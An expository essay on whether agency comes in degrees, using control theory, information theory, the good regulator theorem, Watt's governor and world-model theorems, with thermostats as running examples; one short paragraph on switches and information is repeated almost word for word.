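# Does agency come in degrees? Controllers, representations and the boundary between agents and other systems

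## Control systems, information and the question of degree

Agency is the capacity of a system to act on its surroundings. People, animals and organisations are the usual examples of agents, and rocks and puddles of things that lack agency. Many systems fall somewhere between. A bacterium swims towards sugar, a tree grows towards light, and a thermostat switches on a heater when a room gets cold. Philosophers, biologists, engineers and computer scientists disagree about which of these are agents and whether one system can have more agency than another. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, provides terms for discussing both questions, and one can use them to define an agent as a controller coupled to a representation of what it controls.

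### The thermostat

A living-room thermostat is set to 20 °C. Its sensor measures the air temperature. When the reading falls below 19.5 °C, the thermostat closes a switch and the heater starts. When the reading rises above 20.5 °C, the switch opens and the heater stops. The gap between the two temperatures keeps the heater from switching on and off too often.

The thermostat is the *controller*, a device or process whose output changes the state of something else, the *controlled system*. Here the controlled system is the air in the room. Engineers call the controlled system the plant, and they usually count the heater as part of it because the heater carries out the controller's signal. The 20 °C on the dial is the *target*, or setpoint. An open window, a frosty night or twelve guests in the room are *disturbances*, influences on the controlled system that the controller does not produce.

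Suppose someone opens the window in January. The air cools, the thermostat's reading drops below 19.5 °C, the switch closes, and the heater warms the air until the reading passes 20.5 °C. The controller's output changes the room's temperature, which in turn affects the controller's next output. This is *closed-loop control*, which uses information about the current state of the controlled system. A timer that runs the same heater from six to eight every morning uses *open-loop control*, which doesn't use such information, so the heater runs for the same two hours regardless of the room's temperature.

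Open-loop control requires few resources and works well enough where disturbances are small or predictable. The essay *Feedback is central to agency* illustrates the limits of this approach with a self-driving car. If the car has to follow a single precisely known route, its builders can program every turn in advance. But if there is other traffic, the car has to adjust its path to what its sensors detect.

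### Control schemes

A *control scheme* describes a controller, a controlled system, the disturbances and the signals that link them, usually drawn as boxes and arrows. A very general one appears in Principia Cybernetica's *Control*, a 1996 page from a project in which Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen and others tried to build a philosophy on cybernetic ideas. Their controller contains a part that acts, a representation of the controlled system, and usually a goal with which the acting part compares the representation. The controller may change the controlled system in any way, even destroy it, but the controlled system affects the controller only by changing the representation. For example, a thermostat with a powerful heater could badly overheat a room, but on this description the room can affect the thermostat only by changing its temperature reading.

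Drawing such a scheme does not settle whether it contains an agent. The project's members deliberately defined control broadly, and expected the definition to cover systems that most writers would not call control. In *Special Cases of Control*, Turchin and Heylighen (1996) allow individual parts of the scheme to be reduced to zero. Control without perception is "blind control", as in a household timer. Without action, the controller only represents the controlled system. There may also be no representation separate from the controlled system, as in a harmonic oscillator (an idealised weight on a spring).

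Turchin uses a hydrogen molecule as the example in Principia Cybernetica's *The Harmonic Oscillator as a Control System*. The two protons are the controlled system, and the electron shell that holds them together is the controller. When the distance *x* between the protons differs from its resting value *x*₀, the shell exerts a force *F* = −*k*(*x* − *x*₀) that moves the distance back towards *x*₀, where *k* is the stiffness of the bond. The molecule behaves as if it had a target, though no part of it stores one. Each arrow in the control scheme corresponds to an equation of ordinary mechanics.

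In Principia Cybernetica's *Agent*, Turchin applies the word "agent" to whatever performs an action, including a Newtonian force, because it changes the momentum of a body. By this definition, every working control scheme contains an agent. The definition is too broad to help here, because the disputes concern a narrower sense that includes people but excludes falling rocks.

A narrower definition of control excludes some of the odd cases. Heylighen and Joslyn (2001), in *Cybernetics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, define control as the maintenance of a goal by active compensation of perturbations (disturbances). This definition includes the thermostat and excludes the timer. Whether it includes the spring depends on what "active" means.

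### Entropy and mutual information

Closed-loop control depends on information about the controlled system, and the theory of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948 provides a way to measure it. *Entropy* is uncertainty about a state, measured in bits. If a fair coin lies under a cup, its entropy is 1 bit, the uncertainty that the answer to one well-chosen yes-or-no question removes. For a variable *X* whose possible states *x* have probabilities *p*(*x*), the formula is

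H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

For the fair coin this gives −(½ × −1) − (½ × −1) = 1 bit. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. When all states are equally likely, entropy depends only on their number. Two states give 1 bit and eight give 3 bits.

Now a friend lifts the cup and names the side that is up. The friend is careless, and names the wrong side one time in ten, whichever side it is. Anyone who hears "heads" should put the probability of heads at 0.9, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The report, *Y*, has therefore removed about 0.53 bits. This quantity is the *mutual information* between coin and report, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other:

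I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

Here H(X|Y) stands for the uncertainty about the coin that remains, on average, after the report. The same number comes out of a comparison between the pair and its members:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

The coin and the report are both heads with probability 0.45 and both tails with probability 0.45, and each of the two possible mismatches has probability 0.05. The entropy of the pair is about 1.47 bits. The coin and the report each have an entropy of 1 bit on their own, so the pair's entropy is less than their sum by the same 0.53 bits.

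If the friend is right three times out of four, the mutual information drops to 0.19 bits, and if the friend guesses at random, it drops to zero. A friend who is always wrong provides a full bit, because the listener can reverse every report.

A thermostat's sensor provides information about the room's temperature. If the room is too cold half the time, and the sensor classifies it correctly nine times in ten whether it is cold or warm, the reading and the state of the room have 0.53 bits of mutual information. A heater on a timer is on at seven in the morning whether the window is open or shut, so its state at that hour has no mutual information with the state of the window.

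Mutual information has no direction, so it is the same whether the coin influences the report, the report influences the coin, or some third thing influences both. It also doesn't measure whether a system uses the information. An ordinary thermometer beside the thermostat can share just as many bits with the room without controlling the heating. If someone cuts the wire between the thermostat's sensor and its switch, the 0.53 bits remain, but the thermostat no longer controls the temperature. Turchin pointed out in a dialogue for Principia Cybernetica that a system can receive huge amounts of information, as measured in bits, without using any of it. He proposed judging information by how much it helps a system make predictions, but he offered no unit for that.

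### Criterion, degree and boundary

Discussions of agency often conflate three questions: what makes something an agent, how much of an agent it is, and where its boundaries lie.

Proposed criteria for agency vary widely. The standard theory in philosophy explains agency through intentional action, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the objection that beings incapable of intentional action can also be genuine agents. Writers on artificial intelligence have often required much less. The section *Agents* in the first edition of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* defines an agent as something that acts in an environment, and its examples include a lamp, the wind and gravity as well as a person and a dog. A later edition omits the wind and gravity, keeps the lamp and adds a corporation. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The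 Intentional Stance*, describes a similar range of opinion about slime mould, a brainless single-celled organism that finds short routes through mazes. On his account, a control theorist credits the mould with minimal agency, a cognitive scientist may deny it any, and a developmental biologist treats it as a model case of distributed intelligence.

People who agree on a criterion for agency can still disagree about whether agency comes in degrees. Two people might accept that anything with closed-loop control is an agent. One could hold that a thermostat and a person are then equally agents, as 2 and 1,000 are equally even numbers, and the other that the person is an agent to a much higher degree. In computer science, "strong" and "weak" agency are a stricter and a looser criterion, although the names suggest a scale. According to *Issues in Agent-oriented Software Engineering* (Lind, 2001),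 the strong notion requires a program to represent beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly, while the weak notion requires only certain observable properties: autonomy, reactivity, pro-activity and social ability. A program that meets only the weak criterion may still be very capable.

The *boundary* of an agent separates it from the rest of the world. The candidate for agency could be the thermostat alone or the thermostat with its heater, and a house with a thermostat in each of two rooms could contain one candidate or two. Joslyn (1995), in *Semantic Control Systems*, gives a simple mechanical example. A rock and a board lying side by side are a collection, but with the board across the rock they form a lever, which has a lifting action that neither part has alone. He distinguishes a classical view of systems, on which the relations between the parts make them a whole, from a constructivist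 view, on which a system is whatever an observer marks off from its surroundings. He wants to keep elements of both.

The boundary around one agent is different from the line between agents and everything else, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, someone may be sure that there is agency in a beehive but unsure whether it belongs to the bees, the hive or both.

### What "degree" can mean

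Pregnancy is the standard example of a property without degrees. A woman in her eighth month is further along than a woman in her second, but not more pregnant. If agency is like this, a system either has it or lacks it, and agents differ only in other properties, such as intelligence or power.

Temperature, by contrast, rises continuously from absolute zero on the kelvin scale, and there is no point at which a body starts to have one. 200 K is twice as hot as 100 K, but 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water. Calling one system "twice the agent" of another therefore requires a scale like kelvin. Having zero of a property also differs from the property not applying. The number seven has no temperature, which is not the same as being at absolute zero. A theory of agency has to specify whether a rock has zero agency or whether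 the property does not apply to it.

The view that agency varies continuously is compatible with the view that some systems have too little of it to count as agents. The threshold could be vague, as with baldness, where people call some heads bald and others not, though no particular number of hairs marks the change. It could also be sharp, as when a law makes people adults on their eighteenth birthday.

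Ordered levels are not a continuous scale, because they rank systems without fixing the distances between ranks. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, define five levels of agency for AI systems inside control loops. They measure agency by a system's authority over the control scheme, which may include adjusting the controller's parameters, choosing between strategies or changing the objective. A plain thermostat can do none of these, since its rule is fixed and someone else sets its target. Some rankings of agents, however, do not rank agency. The five classes in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, which Dubberly Design Office's *Intelligent Agents and Multi Agent Systems* (2024) reproduces, run from simple reflex agents to learning agents. They grade intelligence and capability among systems that are all agents already.

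Measuring agency might also require several scales. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* treats it as a combination of preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence. *Agency from a causal perspective* focuses on how systems adapt to change, and distinguishes the speed of adaptation from its effectiveness, its robustness across environments and its generality across goals. With several scales, there may be no overall ranking of two systems. A tree regrows cut branches and shifts its roots when its water source moves, but this takes months or years. A thermostat responds within minutes but copes with little besides heat and cold. Which of them is more of an agent depends on how much weight one gives to speed and to robustness, and the scales don't determine those weights.

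An account of agency can have both an entry condition and a scale. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) hold that every agent is goal-directed but that some goal-directed things are not agents, because agency also requires the right kind of internal hierarchy. Among things with such a hierarchy, they hold, the degree of agency depends on how many levels the hierarchy has and how deep they go.

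### Four positions

One view defines an agent by its parts, as a controller coupled to a representation of the system it controls. A second holds that agency can be stronger or weaker, down to almost none, with no point at which it begins. A third holds that a system must meet certain conditions to be an agent at all, even if the agency of systems that meet them varies in strength. A fourth holds that whether something is an agent, and how much of one, depends on the *frame*, meaning an observer's choices about the system's boundary, what counts as its action and what its goal is.

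## An agent as a controller coupled to a representation

The view that defines an agent by its parts has three conditions. The controller's output must change the state of the controlled system. The controller must contain a representation, which is a state that carries information about that system. The controller's output must also depend on this representation. Whether a thermostat meets these conditions depends mostly on what "representation" means.

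A controller can affect a system without bringing it to the target state. The blogger tsvibt (2022) describes a room with the thermostat set to 90 °F (32 °C) and an air conditioner running in the window. The room still gets hot, but the furnace has to work noticeably harder. tsvibt therefore separates the force of control from its effect on the outcome. The air conditioner still counts as a controller because the room would warm up faster without it.

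Coupling consists of two causal links, one from the controlled system to the representation and one from the representation to the output. Interfering with the representation reveals whether the second link exists. For example, holding a lit match under the thermostat's sensor in a cold room turns the heater off, although most of the air is as cold as before.

Both links also have to persist while the controller works. Someone who knows when a family gets up may set a heating timer to match. The timer then carries information about the family's habits, but it got that information only when it was set, so it keeps heating the house when the family is away on holiday.

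### What counts as a representation

On the weakest interpretation, a state of the controller counts as a representation if it has mutual information with the controlled system and affects the controller's output. A thermostat qualifies because its sensor reading varies with the room's temperature and operates the switch. So does the float in a toilet cistern, which rises with the water and shuts the inlet valve. A rock warming in the sun does not qualify, because its temperature controls nothing. This interpretation doesn't account well for errors. A sensor stuck at 20 °C has no mutual information with the room, so on this interpretation it no longer represents the temperature, whereas most people would say that it represents the temperature wrongly.

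A stricter reading requires the representation to mirror the structure of what it represents. The map of the London Underground keeps the order of the stations but distorts the distances between them. Mathematicians call a mapping that preserves chosen relations a *homomorphism*. For a controller, the most useful relations are those between a state and the states that follow from it. A thermostat's reading rises with the temperature, so it preserves the order of temperatures, but nothing in the thermostat corresponds to the rate at which the room warms. Some heating controllers store that rate, so if a house gains 2 °C an hour and has to get from 16 °C to 20 °C by seven in the morning, they start the boiler at five.

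Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023) explain in *A minimalist account of agency in physics* that likeness alone is a poor test of representation. Likeness is mutual, but a map represents the Underground without the Underground representing the map. Everything also resembles everything else in some respect. They instead explain representation through action, saying that a model represents its target when an agent builds the model and relies on it in dealing with the target.

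On the strictest reading, the controller must have a state it can use when the thing represented is absent. When a car's navigation system loses its satellite signal in a tunnel, it keeps estimating the car's position from its speed and last known location. A thermostat with a disconnected sensor has no comparable state. The heating controller that starts the boiler at five also meets this requirement, because it relies on a temperature the house will not reach for two hours.

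Some writers use "model" more loosely than this. Barzegar and colleagues report that Winning's 2019 doctoral thesis distinguishes three ways in which controllers involve models. Some controllers retain information about things they are not currently tracking, and some work through hypothetical scenarios. The third way is through an implicit model, an idea Winning takes from the biologist Howard Pattee. Every controller that maps inputs to outputs has a model in this sense, simply because it follows a rule.

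### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a paper entitled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". If the title were right, any controller that worked well would model what it controlled, so the definition would need no separate condition about representation.

Their set-up has a system that takes various states with fixed probabilities and a regulator that responds to each state. State and response together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning that it minimises the outcome's entropy. The outcome need not be desirable. A heating system that holds a room at exactly 5 °C is as good a regulator as one that holds it at exactly 20 °C.

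The proof relies on entropy falling when probability becomes more concentrated. Suppose that in one state, which occurs a quarter of the time, the regulator can bring about either outcome A or outcome B. The other states, where it has no choice, lead to A half of the time overall and to B the remaining quarter. If the regulator tosses a coin whenever it has the choice, A has a probability of 5/8 and the entropy is 0.95 bits. If it always brings about A, the probability rises to 3/4 and the entropy drops to 0.81 bits. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes responses to the same state that lead to different outcomes. It may mix responses that lead to the same outcome, but gains nothing by doing so. The simplest optimal regulator makes one fixed response to each state, and Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to responses a model.

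*Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) restates the conclusion, saying that the simplest optimal regulators must be homomorphic images of the system. But such an image can preserve very little of the system's structure. If one response works best in every state, the mapping sends all states to that response and preserves no distinction between them. Richens, Abel and colleagues raise this objection in *General agents contain world models* (2025), and do not treat a deterministic policy (a fixed rule for choosing actions) as meaningful evidence of a model.

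The word "every" in Conant and Ashby's title is also too strong. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the theorem covers only regulators without unnecessary complexity, and leaves out others that perform just as well. The regulator in the proof also has complete access to the system's state, so it never needs to store anything about it, and a rule like "heater on when cold, off when warm" counts as a full model in Conant and Ashby's sense.

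Control theory has a more demanding result, the internal model principle. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) describes it, under suitable conditions, a controller can cancel a class of disturbances perfectly only if it contains a dynamical copy of whatever generates them. Suppose a heater supplies 1 kW for every degree between the target and the reading, and an open window costs the room a constant 2 kW. The temperature settles 2 °C below target, because a smaller gap does not produce 2 kW. Engineers fix this by having the controller add up the gap over time and heat in proportion to the running total. The total stops changing only when the gap is zero, and the heater then supplies exactly 2 kW. The controller now contains a quantity that stays constant when the disturbance does, which is a real structural match. However, the principle requires this match only for perfect cancellation,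 so a thermostat that keeps a room within a degree of its target does not need one.

John Wentworth, a researcher who works on the theory of agents, proposed a repair of Conant and Ashby's theorem in a 2021 blog post. His regulator receives only partial evidence about the system and has to store a summary of it before finding out which task it faces. For example, a forest ranger might watch the sky in the evening and leave a note for a hiker. If the hiker only has to decide whether to take an umbrella, the ranger can write "yes" or "no". If the hiker may have to accept or refuse a bet on rain at any odds, the ranger has to write down the probability of rain, because any two probabilities call for different decisions at some odds. Wentworth's more general result is that when the range of possible tasks is wide enough, an optimal summary has to distinguish between any two bodies of evidence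 that support different probabilities for the system's state. The regulator needs a model because it must store evidence for later use in a variety of tasks, which a thermostat hardly has to do.

### Beliefs that an observer ascribes

Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that does apply to every good regulator, by changing what it means to have a model. In each round, the agent acts, the environment changes and sends back a sensor signal, and the agent's internal state changes in response. An observer chooses a *good set*, the joint states of agent and environment that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if some of these joint states form a *regulating set*, one that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

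For example, suppose a room warms by one degree a minute with the heater on and cools by one degree a minute with it off. A simplified thermostat turns the heater on at 19 °C or below, off at 21 °C or above, and otherwise leaves it as it is. The good set is every state in which the room is between 19 °C and 21 °C. Starting from 19 °C with the heater on, the system cycles forever through four joint states: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. These four states form a regulating set.

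An observer can use this list to ascribe beliefs to the thermostat. When the thermostat is in its "on" state, the temperature is 19 °C or 20 °C, so the observer ascribes to it the belief that the temperature is one of those two. In its "off" state, the ascribed belief is 20 °C or 21 °C. These beliefs also change as they should. When the thermostat is "on", the room must next reach 20 °C or 21 °C. If the sensor then reports 21 °C, the thermostat switches to "off", and the new belief includes the true temperature. The new belief is less precise than the sensor's report, but the theorem allows for an agent that forgets information.

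According to the theorem, an agent is a good regulator of an environment if and only if an observer can interpret it as having beliefs that update consistently and always imply that the goal is met. The proof is short because the regulating set and the ascribed beliefs are the same list, sorted differently. The theorem is therefore very general, but it also means that a system needs only to regulate well to count as having a model.

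Virgo and colleagues use a doorstop to illustrate how easy it is to ascribe beliefs to a system. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the ascribed belief never changes, however complicated the movements of the door and its surroundings. They call this interpretation trivial and see no need to take it seriously. A detective who rules out suspects as evidence comes in is at the other extreme, with beliefs that change with almost every clue. The thermostat is close to the doorstop, but its on/off state has half a bit of mutual information with the temperature if the four joint states of the two are equally frequent.

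This theorem can't show that an agent has representations independently of an observer. The observer chooses the agent's boundary, its goal and the regulating set, and different choices may lead to attributing different beliefs to the agent. Virgo and colleagues add that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system, so the choice is not arbitrary.

### Control without a representation

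The standard example of control without representation is a device that James Watt adapted for steam engines in the 1780s. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage from the arms narrows the steam valve. The engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens again. At a steady speed the angle θ between each arm and the spindle follows from

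cos θ = g / (lω²)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *l* the length of the arm and ω the speed of rotation. With half-metre arms, the angle is about 38° at 5 radians per second (48 turns a minute) and about 57° at 6.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that this governor regulates the engine without representing anything. He contrasted it with an imaginary computing governor that measures the speed, compares it with the target, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve. Watt's device has no such steps. The speed and the arm angle continuously affect each other, and a pair of equations describes the whole process with no reference to representation. The formula above also holds only at a steady speed. Just after a sudden increase in speed, the arms are still at their old angle, so the angle no longer corresponds to the speed.

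William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle of the arms does represent the speed, because the valve linkage uses the angle as a stand-in for the speed. A steam valve can't respond directly to the speed of a flywheel, so Watt's engine needed the arms to convert speed into something that could move the valve.

Bechtel has the better case if a representation is a state that carries information about the controlled system and that the controller uses. The governor also passes the test of the lit match: if someone lifts the arms by hand, the valve narrows and an engine that was running normally slows down. The delay after a change of speed is a weak objection, since a thermometer also takes time to respond and still carries information. But the arms fail the strictest test, because they hang down when the engine stops and can't be used to work out what the engine would do with the valve half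 open. Van Gelder's example therefore shows that good control does not require a model that can be used in this way.

A simpler device can reduce uncertainty about a system without even being correlated with the system's earlier state. If a light switch is equally likely to be on or off, a "reset machine" that pushes it to "off" without checking reduces the entropy of the switch's state from 1 bit to zero. Yet the machine has no mutual information with the switch's earlier position, because it does the same thing in both cases. A second machine might look at the switch and push only when it is on. The switch ends up off either way, so nobody could tell from its final state which machine acted.

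The reset machine succeeds because "off" is always the right push. If the button instead reversed the light at every press, the light would still be equally likely to be on or off after a blind press. A machine could switch it off reliably only if it first detected whether the light was on. How much information a controller needs therefore depends on the system it controls, and a later result in control theory sets a limit on what a controller can achieve without any information.

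A machine could switch the light off reliably only if it first detected whether the light was on. How much information a controller needs depends on the system it controls. A later result in control theory gives a limit on what a controller can achieve without any information.

By Conant and Ashby's standard, the reset machine is still a model of the switch, because it leaves no uncertainty about the outcome and makes one fixed response to each state, even though that response is the same for every state. There is a better reason to connect the machine with information, but it concerns how the switch works, not its current position. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that an optimal policy contains *n* log *m* bits of information about its environment, where *n* is the number of states and *m* is the number of actions available in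 each. Each policy is optimal in only some environments, so anyone who knows that a policy is optimal can rule out the environments where it wouldn't be.

For a switch with two positions and two possible pushes, this is 2 bits. Someone who didn't know the wiring but knew that the reset machine always did the right thing could infer which push turned the light off from each position. The knowledge belongs to whoever built the machine. If an electrician reversed the wiring, the machine would keep pushing the same way and leave the light on.

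### Agent-like behaviour and agent-like structure

The two machines at the light switch produce the same final state but differ inside. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) draws this distinction between behaviour and structure for agents in general. A system shows agent-like behaviour when it steers events towards a target they would have missed without it. It has agent-like structure when it contains a model of the world, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values used to select among those results. The *agent structure problem* is to determine under what conditions the behaviour implies the structure.

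Simple tasks clearly don't require a representation of the environment. In a maze without loops, a robot that keeps to the left-hand wall always reaches the exit, even without a map. On harder tasks, a system could still use a giant look-up table that lists an action for every sequence of observations. With two possible observations at each step, a table that covers 30 steps needs more than a billion rows for the last step alone. The post suggests excluding such tables by limiting the length of a system's description. It then describes a hypothetical scale of agent structure, and a theorem that would give the minimum amount of structure for a system with a given description length, running time and performance. No such theorem, or even a precise conjecture, exists yet.

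In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth (2022) requires a solution to show that a system's world model and search process are separate modules that interact with the rest of the system only through narrow channels. The world model takes in observations, and the search process takes in a goal, queries the world model and outputs a plan. He gives "zero credit" to results such as the good regulator theorem, because they show only that a system behaves as if it had a model.

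A commenter on Wentworth's post doubts that good performance requires such modules, and describes an algorithm that keeps a single plan and improves it in small steps. At each step it generates some possible world models, scores them against the evidence, and adjusts the plan according to the better ones. It never stores a best model, but given enough time it should arrive at the same plan as a system that does.

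Separate modules may still be more efficient. *Feedback is central to agency* considers a self-driving car that searches jointly for an explanation of its sensor data and a plan of action. With 1,000 candidate explanations and 1,000 candidate plans, the car has a million combinations to evaluate. If it first settles on an explanation and then looks for a plan, it has only 2,000 candidates to evaluate. The joint search also has to keep all the old sensor data and repeat demanding calculations. This is a good reason to expect efficient planners to have beliefs, but it doesn't prove that they must.

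### World models in capable agents

Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind come closer to showing that capable agents need models. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider agents that keep making good decisions when their environment changes. Richens and Everitt measure performance by *regret*, which is how far an agent's expected payoff falls short of the best possible. They prove that if an agent has low regret under a large enough set of changes, its policy contains an approximate model of what causes what in its environment. The model's errors shrink in proportion to the regret, and an optimal agent's policy determines the true causal model.

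The method is to find the point at which an agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent should carry an umbrella only if the chance of rain is above 50%. Experimenters tell it that they will make it rain with probability *q* and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the agent starts carrying the umbrella when *q* reaches 0.375, the natural chance of rain *p* follows from 0.375 + 0.625*p* = 0.5, which gives *p* = 0.2. By interfering with other variables in the same way, the experimenters can work out the causal relations between them.

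The result depends on strong assumptions. The agent has to cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, though it is allowed to know which one has occurred. The result holds for "almost all" environments, with exceptions where the probabilities happen to cancel out. Most importantly for the definition of agency, the agent's decision must not affect the environment. A doctor who classifies patients by risk meets this condition, but a thermostat does not, because its output changes the temperature. Richens and Everitt expect the proof to extend to cases like the thermostat.

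Richens and colleagues cover agents that do change their environment. Theirs has a finite number of states, which the agent observes completely. Every state is reachable from every other, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another doesn't change over time. The agent can pursue many different goals, each a sequence of up to *n* subgoals or a choice between such sequences. On each goal it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, where δ is its failure rate. The theorem states that anyone with access to the agent's policy can estimate the probability *P* of each transition with an error of at most

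√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with a probability of 0.3 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 when *n* is 101 and at most 0.007 when *n* is 10,001. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 has to encode the probability to within about 0.02 at the greater depth.

In the proof, the agent faces a series of choices that work like bets. Suppose a worn light switch works three times in ten. The agent can aim for the switch to work at most *r* times in 100 attempts, or more than *r* times. When *r* is low, a competent agent chooses "more than *r*". As *r* rises past 30, it changes to "at most *r*", which reveals that the switch works about 30% of the time. Richens and colleagues tested a version of this method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions,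 but the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

A companion theorem shows that an agent does not need a model if it pursues only immediate results. Its policy can be optimal yet reveal nothing about the transition probabilities, because the agent needs to know which action is most likely to produce the result, but not how likely. The limitation to fully observed environments may be temporary, since *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses partially observed ones.

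These theorems concern what an outsider can extract from an agent's choices. They apply to any architecture, so a look-up table that met the performance requirement would also "contain" a world model. Richens and colleagues state that they prove that the policy contains a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The definition of an agent as a controller coupled to a representation also requires the output to depend on the representation.

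Evidence of that kind has to come from experiments on a system's internals. Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 study of a language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network had an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even for positions outside the training data. Like the match under the thermostat's sensor, the intervention shows that the output depends on the representation.

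### More complex models, more complex agents

Of these accounts, Barzegar and colleagues' comes closest to a general theory of agents as systems with representations. They define an agent as an information-processing system that models its surroundings so that it can interact with them further. Their slogan is "the more complex the model, the more complex the agent". The simplest model sorts incoming data into categories. Its complexity depends on how many elements it has, and then on the relations between pairs of elements, triples and so on.

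They distinguish several levels of agent. At the lowest, the agent only categorises what it receives. At the next, its models affect one another through feedback. A more complex agent also uses stored patterns from its own history when it responds to something new. Beyond that, an agent can construct situations it has never met and use them to choose what to do. A thermostat that sorts temperatures into "too cold" and "warm enough" is at the bottom of this scale, and a chess player who considers a sacrifice is near the top.

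The account excludes systems without parts, since these have no structure with which to organise information, but its threshold for agency is still very low. Barzegar and colleagues accept that even a single electron could count as an agent, because it might categorise its interactions by position and spin. They concede that this is counterintuitive. It is also unclear from the example how an electron would use these categories in its later interactions, as their definition requires.

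Counting elements and relations can also mislead. One thermostat may sort temperatures into a hundred bands and another into two, while both switch the heater at the same temperatures. The first has a more complex model, but the extra bands make no difference to what it does. A measure of the agent would have to count only the distinctions that affect its output. Even then, greater complexity would not obviously make something more of an agent, just as it does not make a clock more of a clock.

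### Necessary, sufficient or neither

On the correlation reading, closed-loop control always involves a representation, because a controller that uses information about the current state must have something that carries that information. The definition then gives a necessary condition for agency if agency requires closed-loop control. Someone who counts the reset machine as an agent will reject that premise, but few people would want to call the machine an agent, because it keeps pushing the switch the wrong way after the wiring changes.

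On the stricter readings of "representation", even closed-loop control does not require one. Watt's governor keeps an engine at a steady speed but contains nothing that could guide it in the engine's absence, and a tree adapts to shade and drought without any internal search that biologists know of. The world-model theorems are consistent with this. They show that an agent needs a model of its environment to succeed at many goals or under many changes, but a simple agent may have one goal and a stable environment.

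Whether a controller coupled to a representation is enough for agency depends on what else one expects of an agent. If control guided by any informative state is enough, thermostats and toilet cisterns are agents. Babcock and McShea would reject that conclusion because they also require an internal hierarchy, as would philosophers who require intentions. A self-driving car that simulates the traffic before it turns is a more convincing candidate, and it satisfies even the strictest reading of the definition. But someone who thinks agents must have purposes of their own can accept that the car runs these simulations and still deny that it is an agent.

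## The case that agency comes in degrees

Engineers could build a series of machines, each slightly simpler than the last, running from a self-driving car that simulates traffic down to a thermostat and then to a device that does nothing. The main reason for thinking that agency comes in degrees is that it is hard to say where in such a series agency would stop.

### The continuity argument

A control scheme can weaken in at least three ways. The controller's representation can become less accurate, its action can become weaker, and the range of disturbances it can handle can shrink. Suppose a house loses 0.2 kW of heat for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. With a 6 kW heater, a thermostat can keep the house at 20 °C until the temperature outside falls below −10 °C. With a 3 kW heater, the limit is 5 °C, and with a 100 W heater it is 19.5 °C. Below these limits, the heater runs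 all the time, whatever the thermostat reads. With a 1 W heater, the thermostat's readings make a difference only when the temperature outside is within 0.005 °C of the target.

No wattage between 6,000 and zero seems to mark the point where control ends. The sensor can deteriorate just as gradually, from one wrong reading in a million to two, then three, until its readings are unrelated to the temperature.

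The argument starts with something that is clearly an agent and weakens one of its parts in steps that are each too small to matter, so the result of every step is still an agent. Taken literally, this wrongly implies that the useless machine at the end of the series is an agent too. Philosophers call this kind of argument a *sorites* paradox, after the Greek word for a heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet a single grain is not a heap. Defenders of degrees avoid the paradox by giving up the yes-or-no question of whether something is an agent. They hold that each step removes a little agency until none is left.

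In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), the biologist Michael Levin points out that every person was once a single egg cell, which most people would describe in terms of chemistry, and that the changes between egg and adult are gradual. Anyone who draws a sharp line between agents and other systems would have to say at which stage of development an agent appears.

The continuity argument depends on the assumption that agency varies as smoothly as the parts it depends on. Some properties don't vary this way. For example, a light comes on all at once even though the pressure on its switch increases smoothly. There could therefore still be a dividing line if something relevant to agency changes abruptly along the series. Testing whether control itself changes abruptly requires a way to measure it.

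### Touchette and Lloyd's bound

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Touchette and Lloyd proved a limit on how much control a given amount of information allows. They treat control as a reduction of entropy. A good heating system, for example, narrows the range of possible temperatures. They accept that control involves more than this, but regard the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite.

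Their model covers a single action. The controlled system starts in a state *X*, the controller takes a state *C* that selects an action, and the system ends in a state *X′*. In open-loop control, *C* is independent of *X*. In what they call a "closed-loop control scheme", the controller's state may be correlated with the system's initial state. The entropy that the controller removes is ΔH = H(X) − H(X′), and the bound is

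ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

The first term on the right is the most entropy that any open-loop action can remove, and the second is the mutual information between controller and system. Each bit of mutual information therefore lets the controller remove at most one more bit of entropy than the best open-loop action can.

The reset machine that always pushes a switch to "off" removes the switch's one bit of entropy entirely through the first term. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) gives the limit as the mutual information alone, which is correct only when open-loop actions cannot reduce entropy.

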